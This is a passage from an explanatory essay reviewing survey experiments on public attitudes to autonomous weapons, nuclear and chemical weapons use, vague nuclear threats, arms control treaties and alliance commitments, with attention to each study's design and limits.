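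*Algorithmic Aversion?* recommends combining the two arguments, so that the campaign appeals both to people who fear accidents and to people who object on principle. This is sensible while the weapons remain unreliable, but if they improved, campaigners who had spent years saying that accuracy matters would find it awkward to explain why it no longer did. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, notes that by 2024 the international campaign was warning about machines that reduce people "to data points", so the dignity argument is already part of its message.

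### Beyond the United States

Nearly all earlier experiments had American respondents, and many used terrorists as the enemy, which could have inflated support for the weapons. In *Mind over Metal* (International Studies Quarterly, 2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed both problems by surveying people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China and varying whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They also varied what respondents read about targeting risks.

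According to Peace Research Center Prague, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. The first finding suggests that sensitivity to civilian risk is not limited to Americans. The second makes it less likely that the large shift in the 2023 study depended on the enemy being Boko Haram.

Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 32% of Chinese respondents were in favour, more than in the United States or Germany (14%) but fewer than in Brazil (36%). Ipsos cautioned that its Chinese and Brazilian samples were more affluent and better connected than the general population, and news about military AI may have changed opinions in the eight years since. This evidence is not enough to attribute the higher Chinese figure to culture or government policy.

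*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a larger survey that did not use experimental scenarios about accuracy. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, Germany and China, about six military uses of AI. The AI advised a human, acted with a human in the loop, or acted alone, each with and without lethal force. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

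The same people judged lethal systems with and without human control and liked the autonomous ones least, a difference that a general aversion to weapons would not produce. This helps address Horowitz's earlier complaint that polls do not separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons.

The best predictor of support across the six uses was the belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish outlook on foreign policy. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mainly predicted attitudes to fully autonomous killing. This is some evidence that people hold a principled objection and apply it to the relevant use, although the two questions are so similar that a link between them is unsurprising. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were, unexpectedly, more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military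 AI as a strategic necessity.

The nine-country survey and Rosendorf's experiments agree more than their main results might suggest. Jungherr and colleagues gave respondents no figures on which system would kill fewer civilians, so their respondents were closer to the control group in the 2023 experiment, where hardly anyone chose the autonomous drone. Forecasting support for a ban would require following the same people over time as real evidence about the weapons came in, which neither study did.

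## Experiments on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and alliances

Before they wrote about autonomous weapons, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed US citizens on how persuasive they found the most common arguments for abolishing nuclear weapons. *Disarming Arguments* (2021), published in the journal Survival, reports that the most persuasive ones concerned nuclear-armed "rogue states" and possible accidents. The least persuasive concerned the cost of an arsenal, the humanitarian impact of using it, and the threats of nuclear terrorism and nuclear war.

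This is awkward for disarmament campaigners, who had based their campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons mainly on humanitarian impact. The argument about rogue states may not help them much either, since someone who fears a North Korean bomb might want North Korea to disarm but the United States to keep its arsenal. Accidents are a better argument for general abolition because they can happen in any country.

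The threat of nuclear war persuaded surprisingly few people, possibly because many Americans think nuclear weapons prevent wars. In *Causal beliefs about nuclear deterrence drive nuclear attitudes but not policy preferences*, Vranka, Rosendorf and Smetana (2024) asked 600 US adults about such beliefs, for instance whether North Korea had made an invasion less likely by acquiring the bomb. These beliefs were more closely tied to other nuclear attitudes and policy preferences among Republicans than among Democrats. Judging by the title, however, changing people's minds about deterrence might change how they feel about the weapons without changing the policies they support.

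### Nuclear and chemical taboos

Scholars call the rejection of a weapon a "taboo" when people consider its use unthinkable, whatever it might achieve. Someone who dislikes nuclear weapons but would use them to save enough soldiers has an aversion, which is weaker. *Atomic Aversion*, an influential American experiment from 2013, found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and attitudes depended largely on whether the weapons would be militarily useful.

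In *The lesser evil?*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) compared attitudes to nuclear and chemical strikes among 2,350 American and British citizens. Respondents were more averse to using chemical weapons, even though they correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive and less discriminating, so the chemical taboo cannot be explained by damage alone.

In a follow-up study, people tended to associate chemical weapons with rogue states and terrorists, and nuclear weapons with modern powers. Perhaps a weapon's reputation depends partly on who is known to have it. But people might also associate chemical weapons with terrorists because they already find the weapons vile. The experiment compares aversion to chemical weapons with aversion to nuclear weapons, so it can show which is stronger but not that either is absolute.

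A later US experiment, *Too Brutal for War*, found the opposite order. Respondents preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. This ranking held even when other features of the strike, such as expected casualties, were the same, which makes the disagreement harder to explain because casualties are an obvious reason to prefer chemical weapons to nuclear ones. The difference may come from the scenarios, the wider choice of weapons or events between the two surveys. For now, it seems safer to conclude that many people judge weapons by type as well as by effect than that the chemical taboo is generally stronger than the nuclear one.

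### Can a vague threat trap a president?

The United States has long been deliberately vague about how it would respond to a chemical attack. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of severe consequences for Iraq if it used chemical or biological weapons, without saying whether the response might be nuclear. Scott Sagan of Stanford University, in *The Commitment Trap*, argued that this policy might make such attacks less likely but would make nuclear war more likely if an attack happened anyway. A president who had hinted at nuclear retaliation would feel compelled to carry it out, partly to keep a reputation at home for honouring commitments.

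In political science, an "audience cost" is the approval a leader loses by backing down from a threat. Suppose 60% of voters would approve of a conventional response to an attack if the president had made no threat, but only 50% would approve of the same response after a nuclear threat. The audience cost would be ten percentage points. For voters to pressure the president into carrying out the threat, using nuclear weapons would also have to be less unpopular than backing down.

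Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf tested this in an experiment published in 2023, with 1,001 American adults recruited through Prolific. Respondents read social media posts by a fictional President Smith, who had learned that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. In one version he made no threat, in another he promised a devastating response and kept all military options open, and in a third he explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 US troops. The president responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

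When the leader used conventional weapons, respondents approved of him about as much after a vague threat as after no threat, but clearly less after an explicit threat of a nuclear strike. After a vague threat, they approved of him less if he used nuclear weapons than if he did not. Neither kind of threat made respondents more likely to want a nuclear strike.

The data therefore give little support to the idea that voters create the trap. The analysis included only 476 people divided among three groups, so its comparison between a vague threat and no threat could have missed a small audience cost. But the trap also requires voters to prefer nuclear use to backing down, and the researchers found a clear preference for backing down.

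They also checked whether respondents had missed the nuclear hint. Another 151 people estimated how likely various responses were after each threat, and rated a nuclear strike only slightly more likely after the explicit one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that people notice the hint but probably do not treat it as a binding promise. This is plausible, though 151 people are too few to show that people consider a nuclear strike equally likely after both threats.

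A president can apparently back down from a vague threat with few consequences, but an adversary who knows this has less reason to believe the threat.

### Arms control and elite cues

The three researchers have also studied whether the public would support limits on nuclear arsenals. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) describes an Ipsos survey of 5,002 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in September and October 2023. In all five countries, more than 85% wanted a new arms control treaty with Russia, and almost 90% approved of one with China. Most respondents did not see Russia's behaviour towards Ukraine as an obstacle to talks.

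*Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports on a survey of 1,000 US adults. At least 84% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported talks with each country. But only 15% of respondents said they knew what New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, was about, and about half had never heard of it. After the researchers explained the treaty, 94% called it important for US security.

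Respondents supported treaties mainly because they thought fewer weapons would reduce the risk of nuclear war. In the 2021 survey, by contrast, the threat of nuclear war was one of the weaker arguments for abolition. The two views are compatible if people think that large arsenals are dangerous but that having no weapons would be dangerous too.

The most common objection was that the other side would cheat. Among Americans, 39% considered this the best argument against a treaty with China and 29% the best against one with Russia. According to the Prague centre's summary, more than a third in every country chose it for Russia, which does not match the 29% for Americans.

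People who favour a treaty they know little about may change their minds easily. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* summarises the 2025 article in which the trio argue that the public relies on "simplified heuristic frames" because arms control is technical. Opinion is therefore open to "elite cues" from experts and politicians who use these frames in their messaging. For example, a senator might say that Russia always cheats, giving voters a reason to oppose a treaty without learning how inspectors would check compliance.

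The article combines a survey in the same five countries with an experiment on elite cues in the United States and the United Kingdom. In their earlier paper on Americans, Smetana and colleagues cited the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a warning that an arms control agreement can become a partisan dispute. They advised supporters of new treaties to explain verification, since opponents could easily exploit the fear of cheating. The advice is sensible, but it depends on the public following the kind of technical argument that, according to their theory, most people avoid.

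### Allies and the use of force

The trio's 2026 experiment on alliances used nationally representative samples in the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Participants used a five-point scale to rate their support for sending their country's forces to stop an invasion. Besides the alliance, the researchers varied whether the victim was a democracy, whether the participant's country had much at stake, and whether intervention would be costly.

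An alliance increased support for defending the victim most in the United Kingdom, followed by the United States, Russia and China. It mattered least in India and Brazil. Peace Research Center Prague reports that Russians were reluctant to defend the victim under any condition, while Chinese and Indian respondents were relatively willing even when the victim was not an ally. Vranka suggests that this willingness may explain the weaker effect in China and India, since an alliance can add less where support is already high. This explanation fits Brazil less well, because the centre does not list Brazilians among the more willing respondents.

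The effect in the United States used to be much stronger, particularly among Republicans, and the researchers think changing Republican attitudes to NATO may be responsible. Differences between the studies could also explain some of the decline, since people may respond differently to an unnamed victim than to a country they know.

The experiment is part of Microcode, a project on public opinion and collective defence that Smetana leads with European Research Council funding. Peace Research Center Prague's *MICROCODE* lists Rosendorf as a team member. Lauren Sukin and colleagues brought the project's first results to a wider audience in 2025 with *Are the United States and Europe still allies?*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They warned that both allies and adversaries of the US increasingly expected Washington to abandon its NATO commitments. They thought a formal withdrawal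 unlikely, but worried that Russia and China might test the alliance and that European governments might start to leave the United States out of their defence planning.

European confidence has not recovered since. DW's *Only 1 in 10 Europeans see US as an ally* (2026) reports a June survey by the European Council on Foreign Relations in which 11% of Europeans considered the United States an ally, down from 16% six months earlier. Most also doubted that it would help if Europe were attacked. Yet in the 2026 experiment, an alliance made Americans more willing to fight for another country. Europeans' doubts may be more about the Trump administration than about American voters.

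### Hypothetical strikes and real crises

Survey experiments generally ask people to judge invented cases, a weakness that is especially serious for nuclear strikes. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers have no recent case to check the answers against. A real attack would bring pictures of the dead, fear of retaliation and constant argument in the media. Anger could make people more willing to strike back and fear could make them less willing, so it is unclear whether the surveys overstate or understate support for a strike.

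*The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* used list experiments to test whether people hide their views on using chemical weapons. In a list experiment, respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. One group gets a list of harmless statements, and a second group gets the same list plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The study compared such estimates with answers to direct questions and found that between 10% and 17% of Americans misstate their views. The aversion to chemical weapons in *The lesser evil?* may therefore be partly a reluctance to admit support for them. This would affect the comparison with nuclear weapons only if people were more embarrassed about supporting one than the other.

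The finding about vague threats could still hold even if the approval ratings were unrealistic, because an experiment measures differences between groups. If every respondent is somewhat too willing to approve of a strike, approval rises in every group, and the gap between them need not change.

But a crisis might also change the gap. President Smith had no opponents in the experiment, whereas a real president's rivals would call it a broken promise if he threatened devastation and then ordered a limited conventional strike. Voters might then come to see a vague threat as a firm one. The trio's work on elite cues gives a reason to expect this, so the experiment may understate how much a vague threat can hurt a president politically.

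The researchers point out that an American president gained approval across party lines after ordering conventional strikes in response to Syria's use of chemical weapons. This real case gives some support to their assumption that voters can accept a conventional response to a chemical attack. But the Syrian attack killed no American troops, while the one in the experiment killed 650.

Leaders, who decide whether to launch a nuclear strike, may think differently from the public. The trio's 2024 comparison of British parliamentarians with citizens found substantial gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Research Article*. Smetana and Onderco's German survey, *Elite public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, had also found differences on nuclear use and on NATO's nuclear sharing. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*,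 attributes such gaps to the public's low interest in and limited knowledge of nuclear weapons. Polls of citizens are therefore a poor guide to the views of the people who would advise on a strike or order one.

In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana and Vranka, working with two other scholars but without Rosendorf, tested whether public opinion influences elite views on nuclear use. They gave British parliamentarians and British and American government employees scenarios with different levels of public support for a nuclear strike. The scenarios included a response to an Iranian chemical attack, retaliation against North Korea, and a nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan. Public support made participants more willing to endorse nuclear use and affected whether they expected national leaders to order a strike, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite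 preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

This answers the complaint that public attitudes are irrelevant to the decision, but the officials were also judging hypothetical cases, and members of parliament do not order nuclear strikes either. The 2023 article on vague threats also acknowledges that presidents may believe voters will punish them for backing down even if voters would not. A president who believes this could still fall into Sagan's trap.

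Microcode plans to make its experiments more vivid with video, sound and pictures. This could bring respondents closer to the emotions of a crisis, though they still wouldn't face its consequences. The project also plans to add focus groups and interviews with decision-makers.

The surveys are probably a better guide to the politics of treaties than to decisions about nuclear strikes, because the public has had time to influence treaties. Smetana and colleagues note that public pressure helped bring about the pauses in nuclear testing in the late 1950s and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and that mass protests gave arms control talks new momentum in the 1980s. Those campaigns lasted for years, whereas a president might have to decide on a nuclear strike within hours, before anyone could poll the public.
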